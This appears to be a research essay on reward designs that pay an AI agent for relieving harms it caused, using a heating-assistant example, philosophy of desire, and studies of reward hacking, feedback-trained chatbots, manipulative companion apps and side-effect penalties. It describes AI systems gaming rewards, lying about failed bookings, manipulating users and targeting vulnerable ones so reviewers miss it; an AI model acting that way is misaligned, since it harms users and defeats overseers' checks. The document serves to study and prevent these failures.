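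Letting the second-order preference compete avoids this absurdity but doesn't solve Parfit's case, since he stipulates that the wish not to be addicted is weaker than the craving. A more selective revision would ignore only the *satisfaction* of unwanted desires and keep counting their frustration. The addict's injections would then count for nothing, pain would still be bad, and an hour of cold followed by heat would leave Ana 10 points worse off. Satisfying a love of music that she was happy to have would still count as a benefit. Parfit allows that other revisions might meet his objections, though he doesn't discuss this one. An agent that can make people welcome their cravings could still exploit this revision, as it could the global theory.

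### Wants created by their supplier

Another approach looks at where a desire came from. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith used it to challenge the belief that richer societies need ever more goods. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), he imagines a man attacked every morning by demons that make him crave silk shirts on some days and chamber pots or orange squash on others. However odd these cravings are, there is every reason to help him find the goods that quell them. But if the man cultivated the demons himself, and trying to satisfy them stirs them up further, he might be better off with fewer demons than with more goods.

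Galbraith's objection applies when the process that satisfies a want also creates it, not when a want is merely strange or frivolous. Producers create wants actively, through advertising and salesmanship, and passively, because people want what they see their neighbours enjoying. Production then fills "a void that it has itself created", so its defenders cannot justify it by pointing to the void. He concludes that nobody can assume welfare is greater at a higher level of production, since it may be the same. Singer's ledger implies something similar when each new want adds a debit and each purchase cancels one.

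The chapter also contains a case closer to Ana's than advertising is. A humanitarian keeps asking passers-by for money to buy hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking over pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full. Galbraith uses the case to mock economists who ignore how wants arise. Taken literally, it describes a harm-and-relief cycle, which a hospital would encourage by paying the doctor for each patient he treated.

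Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He accepts that people would not want most of the goods of civilised life if other people did not produce them, and says that innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex. But he argues that it doesn't follow that acquired wants are unimportant. Nobody would want novels if no one had written any, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope is not "original with himself" in Galbraith's sense. Schools deliberately teach children a taste for literature, and some employ writers to do it. If wants created by producers didn't matter, literature and every other art would be worthless.

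Hayek also denies that producers determine what people want. Each producer tries to influence consumers, but competitors, neighbours and habit also influence them, and consumers still choose among the offers. He concedes that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine wants.

Hayek's literature example is a good objection to any rule that ignores desires because of their origin alone. His second argument, about competition, is much weaker in Ana's case, because the assistant controls the heating in her house and has no competitor there, so it can reliably decide when she will want heat. It also doesn't need to persuade her. Galbraith remarks that a hungry man need never be told of his need for food, and he takes the fact that advertising can create a want as evidence that the want isn't urgent. That inference fails for the doctor's victims,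 whose need for treatment is as urgent as any, although the doctor caused it. Ana's wish for heat is likewise one of Hayek's innate wants, even when the assistant caused the cold that prompted it.

So a rule that discounts desires by their origin must not discount the need itself. Suppose the assistant has made the house cold, and an hour of heating loses 3 points for the fuel it uses. If Ana's wish for heat counts for nothing because the assistant created it, heating the house scores −3 and leaving her cold scores 0. The rule would penalize Ana for what the assistant did to her. The doctor still ought to treat the people he has run over, and it is reasonable to conclude only that he earns no credit overall for treating them. A developer could get that result by keeping the 10-point value of the relief and also subtracting points for the harm.

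How a desire arose may still matter in a narrower way. Teaching a child to read and frightening a customer into buying insurance both create a desire, but they use different means, and the pupil can usually approve of how they were taught once they understand it. Asking whether a person would approve of how their desire was created is more promising than a general ban on creating desires. It requires knowing how each desire arose and what the person would think of that process, which a count of satisfied desires doesn't include.

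### Counting the suffering itself

The accounts so far mostly treat Ana's cold hours as a problem about the status of her desires, but a hedonist can say that the hours felt bad. On this view, she loses 10 points for each hour of cold, and nothing the assistant does later removes that loss. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay suggests giving the most weight to how a person's brain responds during an experience, rather than to what the person predicted or later remembers. That would mean using the −10 Ana gives the cold while she is in it, rather than the −4 she gives it from a warm house.

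But a hedonist could defend the cycle if warming up is itself a pleasure, with value w. A one-hour cold spell followed by relief is then worth w − 10, so it benefits Ana if w is more than 10, and a four-hour spell benefits her if w is more than 40. Callicles could readily accept this calculation. In most cases the pleasure of relief is probably too short to make up for the wait, but this depends on people's experience, and a brief discomfort followed by intense relief could be an exception. Some philosophers would refuse to subtract the suffering from the pleasure. *Minimalist Axiologies* (Ajantaival, 2024) opens by asking whether creating other things can counterbalance suffering at all, and on a minimalist answer no value of w would be enough.

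Hedonism also can't count harms that people never notice. Suppose the cold were so brief that Ana barely felt it, and the assistant used it to win her gratitude for a rescue she didn't need. An objective-list theory, which holds that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them, can count this directly as bad for her. Parfit's examples of bad things include being manipulated, being deceived, and being deprived of liberty or dignity. A desire-based theory can imply something similar if it covers everything people want for their own lives and not just what they feel. Parfit calls this the Success Theory. It implies that deceiving someone who strongly wants not to be deceived is bad for them even if they never find out.

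These theories leave the developer to assign the weights. If w is 12, the manipulation must have a value of −2 or lower before the cycle stops benefiting Ana, and a list of goods and evils does not supply that number. The advantage of these theories is that they count the harm separately, so the assistant cannot cancel it by making the later relief more welcome.

Parfit ends the appendix by suggesting a composite view, without fully endorsing it. Perhaps pleasure in most things has no value by itself, and knowledge, love or the awareness of beauty has none if the person takes no pleasure in it. The benefit would then come from having such things while strongly wanting them. This explains why creating a desire for music or Hayek's novels can benefit someone, since these are worth having. The addict's craving is just as strong but leads only to the next injection. On this view, an agent could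 do people good by giving them new desires, but only for things worth wanting.

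## What experiments and deployed systems show

None of the studies below documents a learning system that harmed a person or a process and earned reward for repairing the damage. This is only limited evidence that such systems don't exist, because most of the researchers were studying something else, such as flattery or apps that make it hard to leave. Their results are still relevant to parts of the mechanism. The closest match is a game-playing agent that steps off a square so that it can score by stepping back on.

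### Undoing progress in order to repeat it

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of nine small grid worlds that researchers designed in 2017 to test agents for safety problems. In some of them, the agent's score can differ from what the designer wants, so Çağatan and Zhao report both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures the designer's aim. In Boat Race, the agent earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the designer wants it to complete laps of the circuit.

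The researchers first tested four models without training them on the task. The prompts included the grid and the available moves but not the goal or the rewards. In one run, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two cells from about the 36th move onwards, even though it wrote in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. Across 100 episodes it averaged 9.4 points of observed reward and 12.7 of hidden reward. A reasoning version of Qwen3 completed laps and scored higher on both measures, averaging 24.1 and 48.4, so GPT-5-mini may simply have misunderstood the task. Confusion did play a part for the non-reasoning version of Qwen3, whose hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0 when the researchers told it to complete laps.

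Çağatan and Zhao found stronger evidence by training four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on the observed reward. Before training, all four scored near the bottom and showed no such gap between observed and hidden rewards. After training, all four had settled into repeatedly stepping onto one arrow tile and back off. The two larger models earned about 22 points of observed reward and almost no hidden reward. A mild bonus for varied output didn't stop this behavior, and a stronger one made the output incoherent.

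Laps yield about 24 points of observed reward, so the loop didn't yield more than the intended behaviour. The models found the loop early, and training reinforced it before they had ever tried a lap. The calculations for Ana's house compare cycling with the best alternative, but an assistant that learns by trial and error could settle into cycling because it works better than anything the assistant has tried so far, even if steady warmth would yield just as much reward.

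Boat Race meets all four conditions on a small scale. The agent can undo its progress and make it again, it earns more for crossing the tile than it loses by stepping back, and training connects the two moves. Imitation and role play are poor explanations for a gap that appeared only with training. But moving the boat back one square harms nobody, so the result shows that training can produce the cycle, not whether it would do so if the cycle harmed a person.

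Similar loops appeared before language-model agents. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a 2018 study in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games using learned reward functions. In Private Eye, the agent collected learned reward by moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, without making the arrest. In Montezuma's Revenge, it climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung. The learned function gave credit for being close to success, and succeeding would have ended the game. Like the boat in CoastRunners, these agents exploited a faulty reward without having to damage anything first.

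At least one recent training objective for language models would also reward damage. *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models* (2025) describes training a model to repair faulty programs over several turns. The reward that worked best gives 1 point each time the program goes from broken to working between one turn and the next, and includes a penalty for badly formatted commands. In the notation of the heating example, a is 1 and b is 0. Over six turns, and ignoring the formatting penalty, a model that repairs the program immediately and then leaves it alone earns 1 point. A model that makes the same repair, then breaks and repairs the program twice more, earns 3.

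Those figures assume that the exercise continues after the first success. For the model to learn to break working code, credit for the repair would also have to reach the previous turn, when the model broke the code. The safety of the self-correction bonus depended on the same issue. The objective meets the third condition, but its existence is not evidence that any model repeatedly broke and repaired code.

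### A drone paid for each fire it finds

Written scenarios come closer to real harm. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models that have learned to exploit rewards in fairly harmless tasks also do so in new kinds of task. A language model wrote the scenarios, each a single prompt that describes a task and explains how the reward will be calculated.

In one scenario, a drone earns a point for every hotspot it detects. A hotspot must be at least 300°C, but the highest current reading is 87°C, so the drone would earn no points by reporting accurately. Some models proposed starting fires for the drone to find, and others refused. *Appendices supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking* includes refusals in which models call this arson and warn of deaths, injuries and destroyed property.

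A model that proposes setting a fire has inferred from a description that causing harm would bring reward, which is the planning route to the fourth condition. The prompt specifies the reward, and no fire is actually set. The scenario also lacks relief, because the drone earns its point for detecting a fire and nothing extra for putting it out. If the developer rewarded the drone for each fire it extinguished, the scenario would be a full harm-and-relief cycle.

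Role play remains a serious alternative explanation, because a model writing one reply to an obviously artificial prompt may be continuing a story. One of the models that refused described the scenario as "a clear test" of its behaviour. Models that had just learned from examples of reward exploitation may instead be imitating those examples. The scenario shows that some models can connect the harm with the payment, but not what they would do with a real drone over many flights.

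### Recommenders that move their users' tastes

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses simulated recommender systems to study how a system might change what people want. It represents each item and each user's preferences as lists of numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the item's value to the user, which the model treats as engagement. Suppose each list has one entry, for crime drama, and a show scores 1. A user whose taste for crime drama is 1 yields 1 point of engagement, and a user whose taste has grown to 3 yields 3 points. A recommender rewarded for engagement can therefore increase its reward by strengthening the user's taste for crime drama.

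The simulated users' preferences changed according to a model from earlier work. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement drove their preferences towards a single point. A recommender that looked only one step ahead did the same, but less strongly. When users received random recommendations, their preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in a different direction.

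Carroll and colleagues scored each recommender by how far users' preferences moved away from paths that the researchers considered safe. By that measure, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a recommender with a built-in penalty for such shifts. These percentages describe departures from a chosen standard, so they don't measure how much harm a user suffered.

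The simulation illustrates the fourth condition for preference change, since the system trained over a long horizon learned to use earlier recommendations to raise later engagement. It doesn't show a harm being relieved, because users whose tastes have shifted don't feel deprived of anything. The main rival explanation is that the result comes from the simulation's design. The researchers gave the simulated users tastes that could shift, and a recommender can exploit only the shifts that the model allows. They noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

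### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

Two years later, Micah Carroll helped lead a similar experiment on chatbots, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the current version of the chatbot held conversations with another language model, which played the user and rated them. The researchers then trained the chatbot to produce more of what earned approval and less of what didn't. They used about 128,000 different opening situations of four kinds.

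| Conversation | What simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Nothing about the advice itself, but users who took the risk enjoyed it and rated later replies higher | Leave out the dangers |
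| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Before training, the chatbot had almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations.

The advice conversations come closest to Ana's case. The chatbot's first reply changes what the user does, and that change raises later ratings. Training linked the reply to those ratings over only two steps, which is as many as the heating cycle needs. But the simulation stipulates that the harm gives the user pleasure, so the chatbot has nothing to relieve, and Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic. In the booking conversations, the tool fails through no fault of the chatbot, and the chatbot can't repair it. None of the four kinds of conversation let the chatbot cause a problem and then solve it, so the experiment couldn't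 have found a harm-and-relief cycle even if this kind of training tends to produce one.

In a further test on the therapy-style conversations, only 2% of users were open to manipulation. The researchers gave those users background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and described the rest as independent. The trained chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart, encouraging harmful wishes in the vulnerable users and giving the others sensible advice. This wins more approval than treating everyone alike, because independent users would disapprove of the encouragement and vulnerable users would disapprove of the caution. The chatbot did this even when the descriptions did not say outright that a user was gullible.

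Such targeting would make a harmful cycle hard to find. If 2% of users were vulnerable, a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would come across two of them on average. The chatbot trained with that share of vulnerable users also scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. If Ana's assistant served thousands of homes, it could leave the heating alone where residents checked the boiler's log and run its cycles in the few homes where they never did.

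Safeguards during training helped only partly. Making safety examples up to three quarters of the training data did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, but it improved scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking conversations, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot then learned to discourage people from booking, which the second model often failed to remove. When the chatbot wrote out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, though this reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply.

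The behaviour grew steadily during training, which suggests that the reward caused it. The same growth occurred in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Imitation may explain where the chatbot got its phrases. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that language models can learn manipulative behaviour just by copying text from the internet.

A more serious objection is that language models played the users, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. The researchers reply that a small minority of real people giving such feedback would be enough to cause the problem. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not clearly increase compared with horizons of one or two steps. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about slower forms of influence.

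### What real users rate highly

The 2024 experiment assumed that some people would approve of treatment that is bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on ratings from real users of Claude.ai, the chat service of Anthropic, the AI company where Sharma and McCain work. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which the assistant might leave someone with false beliefs, replace that person's moral judgment with its own, or take over decisions that depend on the person's values. Claude models classified the conversations, and over 95% of their severity ratings came within one level of a human's.

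Among more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs up more often than average. This held for all three kinds of disempowerment. The finding makes the simulated feedback more believable, but it doesn't show that people preferred the worse reply, because users rated whole conversations and never saw an alternative.

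The ratings also depended on what users noticed. Conversations that showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief too scored above average. Conversations in which users had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values scored well below average. In these, users often expressed regret, for example after sending a message the assistant wrote and then feeling it wasn't really theirs. Likewise, Ana could mark the assistant down for the cold only if she knew the assistant had caused it.

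Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model, another name for the reward model in RLHF, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, sampled up to 32 replies to each, and had the model choose the best. Choosing from more replies didn't much change how often the chosen reply was disempowering. The preference model therefore didn't amplify the problem, as raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might, but it didn't correct it either.

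The ratings are relevant to the third condition because a score based on approval may not subtract a harm the user hasn't noticed. They don't show that an assistant learned to cause such harm to gain approval. Users usually asked for the validation or the verdict, so the assistant may have been giving them what they wanted.

For a second analysis, the researchers examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe form, appeared in 0.076% of them (about one in 1,300). Users appeared severely vulnerable in roughly one conversation in 300. Severe dependence on the assistant was rarer, but appeared in more than one in 10,000. Some dependent users consulted the assistant before almost every action and worried about message limits or losing a conversation. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence,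 the user's other sources of support had collapsed.

The company sets the message limits, and the study contains no evidence that training rewarded the assistant for being unavailable. This limits what can be concluded from users' distress when they lose access and relief when they regain it, even though that pattern would resemble a harm being created and then relieved. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether the assistant had made people dependent or whether people in difficulty had sought it out. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, with a sharp rise around June. New models, a changing mix of users and greater willingness to confide could each explain part of the increase.

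### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, and their makers have a commercial reason to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user tries to end a conversation. Across three sets of earlier chatbot conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, so an app can use a goodbye to recognise when to intervene.

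The researchers audited six popular apps, collecting 200 replies to farewells from each. GPT-4o wrote the users' side of the conversations and the goodbyes came from a prepared list, although the researchers describe the farewells as real. Two coders checked the replies for emotional manipulation, such as making users feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. They found none in the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation.

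To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 adults to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies chosen at random, and participants could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a second experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app, on a scale up to 100. The table combines results from both experiments. The neutral reply was plainer in the second experiment.

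| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in words | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demands an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
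| Says it exists only for the user and begs | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. It is harder to establish whether they did so by creating distress that staying then relieved. After the chat, participants rated how they had felt when they read the reply. Guilt didn't explain the extra time or messages for any of the five, and the begging reply, which seems most likely to cause guilt, had the smallest effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages, as people wrote back to object. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers coded by hand, about three quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered out of politeness.

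The promise of one more thing fits the pattern better because it creates a small want that the user can satisfy only by staying. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, this reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left expected enjoyment of the conversation unchanged at around 57. The effect was as large after five minutes as after fifteen. Participants seem to have acquired something like Socrates' itch. The experiments show that the reply created a want, and they show the behaviour that followed, but nobody measured whether staying satisfied participants' curiosity or whether they were glad to have stayed.

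Guilt might work differently on someone who has talked to the same companion for months. De Freitas and colleagues expected guilt to require a closer relationship than a single session could provide. Some people in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied treated the assistant as a romantic partner and feared losing it. A plea not to leave could cause such a person real distress, and staying could relieve it, but neither study tested this.

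In terms of the four conditions, a companion app can create the want with one sentence and presumably satisfy it with the next. If its operator measures time in the chat, promising one more thing adds about 82 seconds compared with a neutral farewell, and the user's irritation doesn't reduce that measure. The fourth condition has no direct support. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the apps' makers wrote the tactics into the apps' instructions or the tactics emerged from training. The apps could also plausibly be imitating people, who plead with each other at partings in much of the fiction and dialogue that language models learn from. Several of the apps let users talk to invented characters, so some of the replies may be role play.

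Flourish produced no manipulative replies, which suggests that the makers' choices matter, but it differs from the other apps in more than its business model. Comparing successive versions of one app with the same written instructions would be more informative. If training on engagement produced the tactics, they should become more common from version to version.

The last column of the table shows that the begging and the grabbed arm made people much more inclined to give up the app, so these tactics could lose its maker money in the end. The promise of one more thing did not have this effect, although readers recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. It also held people longest, and a company watching for cancellations would have had no warning about it.

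## Judging the agent against what would have happened without it

A companion app that promises one more thing and then says it has helped the user, compared with leaving that user curious. Compared with a plain goodbye it has done nothing for them, because they would not have been curious in the first place. Relief therefore counts as a gain from some baselines and not from others. Research on how to stop agents damaging their surroundings has worked out much of what follows from each choice. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three baselines:

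- the starting state, which is the world as it was when the agent began
- inaction from the start, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted
- inaction from the present step, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action

To apply these to Ana, we score each hour as her comfort minus what it would have been under the baseline. The assistant switches off the heating, waits two hours and then warms the house.

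| Hour | Assistant's action | House afterwards | Against the starting state | Against inaction from the start | Against inaction from the present step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | switches heating off | cold | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 2 | does nothing | cold | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| 3 | does nothing | cold | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| 4 | heats the house | warm | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | | | −30 | −30 | 0 |

Only the last column shows the reheating as a gain, because by hour 4 the baseline includes the effects of the assistant's own interference. If the assistant did nothing from then on, the house would stay cold, so warming it earns the full 10 points.

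Now suppose the boiler failed by itself in hour 1 and the assistant restarted it in hour 4. The starting-state baseline again gives −30, although the assistant caused none of the cold. Both inaction baselines give 10. Of the three, only inaction from the start rewards a genuine rescue and penalizes a staged one. The natural-shifts reward, examined in the next section, applies this baseline to how a person's preferences develop.

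If the score is a plain difference, though, the first two baselines create the same incentives. The assistant can't alter either one, so each only subtracts a fixed amount from the sum of Ana's comfort, and steady warmth remains the best policy. The assistant can alter the third baseline by cooling the house. If the house stays as the assistant leaves it, the third column is the sum of changes in Ana's comfort, and the total is 0 no matter how long she was cold.

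### Charging for the harm when the agent causes it

The zero in the last column depends on the 10 points that the assistant lost in hour 1. Without that penalty, the cycle would earn 10, as it does under the request reward. The penalty can easily be left out when a harm takes time to appear. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is intact at first, and by the time it falls off the end and breaks, the baseline already includes the broken vase.

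The same thing would happen in Ana's house if it were well insulated. Suppose the house stays warm for an hour after the assistant switches off the heating, then goes cold in the second hour. In hour 1 the house is as warm as it would have been anyway, so the assistant loses nothing. In hour 2 the assistant does nothing, which by definition matches the baseline. In hour 3 it heats the house and earns 10. The score doesn't include the hour Ana spent in the cold.

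This research addresses the problem with inaction rollouts, which simulate what would happen if the agent took no further action. The developer compares a rollout from the state after the agent's action with one from the baseline state. How well this works depends on how far ahead the rollouts run. The table gives the scores for a four-hour evening in the insulated house, where the assistant turns the heating off in hour 1 and reheats the house in hour 3.

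| Hours compared | Switching off | Reheating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current hour | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The current hour and the next | −10 | 20 | 10 |
| All remaining hours | −30 | 20 | −10 |

The second row counts the cooling against the agent, but the agent still gains as much from the cycle as in the first row. The relief takes effect at once and the harm does not, so the same two-hour window includes two hours of relief and only one of harm. Only the last row shows the true harm of the cycle, which is the single hour that Ana was cold.

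That agreement is no accident. Let W_t be the comfort Ana would have over the whole evening if the assistant did nothing after step t. With full rollouts, the score for step t is W_t − W_(t−1), so the scores add up to

W_H − W_0.

W_H is the comfort she actually had, and W_0 is the comfort she would have had if the assistant had never acted. A complete comparison from the present step therefore gives the same total as a comparison with inaction from the start. The totals match only if the comparison weights gains and losses equally, the model of the house is correct, and the rollouts leave nothing out. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the results of inaction, and they note that an earlier method, which compares rollouts at a single later step, misses any effect that comes after that step.

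Even with full rollouts, the penalty does not cover harm the agent does by neglect. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that doing nothing is disastrous for an agent driving on a highway. Krakovna and colleagues add that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since a crash would have spilled it anyway. Suppose Ana's boiler stays on only if the assistant sends it a command every hour. The assistant can then cool the house by skipping a command, and the penalty measured against inaction is zero. If it also earns the request reward, it gains 10 points per cycle.

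A baseline of inaction from the start has the same gap, because the house would also be cold if the assistant had never sent a command. Lindner and colleagues mention an older definition by Armstrong and Levinstein, in which the baseline is a world where nobody ever deployed the agent. This is a better comparison for Ana, because in that world she would still have the working thermostat she had before the assistant arrived.

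### Factories that produced waste in order to destroy it

A carbon-credit scheme shows what people did when they were paid for relieving a harm, with nothing deducted for creating it. Some chemical plants produce HFC-23 (trifluoromethane) and sulphur hexafluoride, both powerful greenhouse gases, as waste. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, companies could earn tradable credits by destroying these gases. In Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, the carbon-market specialist Lambert Schneider explains that each tonne destroyed earns thousands of credits, which could be worth more than it cost to destroy the gas. According to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015), the revenue could even exceed the cost of making the plant's main product.

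In the notation of the heating example, the credit for relief, a × D, was larger than the cost c, and the weight on harm, b, was 0. In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) examined the Russian plants in Joint Implementation, one branch of the scheme. Their abstract, quoted in the Adam Smith Institute's *Why the answer is a carbon tax and not carbon credits*, reports that all the projects increased their waste gas "to unprecedented levels" once they could earn more credits by producing more of it. According to Scientific American, the increase happened between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013, and the KCKK Polymer plant in the Kirov region was one of the sites.

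Physics Today reports that output of the main product did not rise correspondingly at two or more of the plants, which suggests that the extra waste there was not just a result of higher production. Schneider put the excess credits from four Russian plants at 28 to 33 million since 2011. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) gives a much larger figure of 600 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, but that comes from a parallel study of the whole scheme, most of which did not involve these gases.

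If the plants destroyed the extra gas, it did not warm the climate directly. The harm came through the credits, which let their buyers emit more in exchange for emission cuts that had never happened. Schneider called this "damaging the climate for profit" in Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate*.

Paying for each tonne destroyed compares a plant with an imaginary one that has produced the same gas and is about to release it. This baseline assumes inaction only from the present step, so the plant isn't penalized for producing the gas. Regulators had seen the danger in an earlier branch of the scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). *Perverse incentives under the CDM* describes safeguards there that were meant to set a realistic baseline for HFC-23 projects, and reports that they had failed, based on evidence Schneider published in 2011. Supervision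 in Joint Implementation was even weaker in one respect, because national governments regulated 97% of the projects themselves, according to Climate Home News.

The European Union responded in 2011 with a regulation that barred HFC-23 project credits from its emissions trading system starting in 2013. This sets a to 0 for anyone selling into the European market, which removes both the reason to produce extra gas and the reward for destroying gas that a plant would have produced anyway. A scheme could keep that reward by paying only for the amount of waste that was normal before payments began, which is close to using inaction from the start as the baseline. But a plant that found a way to run more cleanly would still have a reason to produce waste up to that amount.

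### What side-effect penalties measure

Researchers developed the three baselines for penalties, which the designer subtracts from an agent's ordinary reward. At each step the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β·d(s_(t+1); s′_(t+1)),

where s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state has moved from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The aim is to prevent side effects such as a broken vase without anyone having to list every object the agent might damage.

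Krakovna and colleagues propose a measure called relative reachability. Let R(x; y) be γ_r^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y by the quickest route and γ_r is a discount factor. If the agent can never get there, R is 0. The measure is the average, over all states z, of

max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0).

Relative reachability measures how many states are harder to reach than they would have been under the baseline. Breaking a vase scores badly because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

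The measure that Krakovna and colleagues use gives a score close to zero to any harm that the agent can easily reverse. Suppose Ana's house has only two states, warm and cold, each one step from the other. With γ_r = 1, the assistant can reach both states from either one, so a cold house counts as no deviation at all. With γ_r = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, warmth is one step further away than it should be, and the deviation is (1 − 0.99) ÷ 2 = 0.005. To outweigh the 10 points that the request reward gives for one cycle, β would have to exceed 2,000, and the highest value they tried was 300. Because the measure suits permanent damage, a developer who wants to prevent harm-and-relief cycles can borrow the baselines but has to measure how far Ana's comfort deviates from them.

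The researchers tested the baselines in two experiments. In both, a simple learning agent moved around a small grid for 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs. They chose β separately for each penalty, using a measure of good behaviour that the agent never saw, so a bad choice of β probably doesn't explain the failures.

In the first test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it removes the dish from the belt. With the starting state as baseline and relative reachability as the measure, the agent took the dish away, because eating is irreversible and it could avoid a penalty only by preventing the meal. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. Both inaction baselines gave nearly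 perfect behaviour, because the person would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing. In Ana's house, an assistant with the starting state as its baseline might shut a window that she had opened to air the bedroom.

In the second test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it falls off the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. When the baseline was inaction from the start and the measure was discounted reachability, the agent took the vase off, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation, and the agent was penalized at every step until it restored the expected outcome. This is called offsetting, in which an agent undoes the effects of its own earlier actions. When the baseline was inaction from the present step, the agent left the vase safely off the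 belt under every measure the researchers tried, and an agent with no penalty almost always did the same.

Offsetting could make Ana's problem worse. Suppose her boiler fails by itself, and the assistant earns 10 points for each request it fulfils and loses 1 point for every hour in which the temperature differs from what it would have been without the assistant. It heats the house and earns 10 points, then loses a point for every hour it keeps the house warm. Letting the house go cold again stops the loss and leads to another request. The penalty was meant to restrain the assistant, but it gives the assistant a second reason to let the house go cold. A penalty that counts only losses of Ana's comfort would avoid this, because the assistant would lose no points for keeping the house warmer than the baseline.

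### Reasons to repair

Offsetting is sometimes right, which makes inaction from the present step a less obvious choice of baseline. An agent that accidentally cools Ana's house, for example, ought to undo what it has done. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives another example, in which an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase indoors. A penalty that uses the present-step baseline and full rollouts penalizes the agent for the vase as soon as it opens the door. That penalty stays the same whether or not the agent then closes the door, and once the agent is outside, inaction would lead to a broken vase anyway. The agent therefore has no reason to close the door. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the vase should still be whole, so the agent avoids a penalty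 by closing the door.

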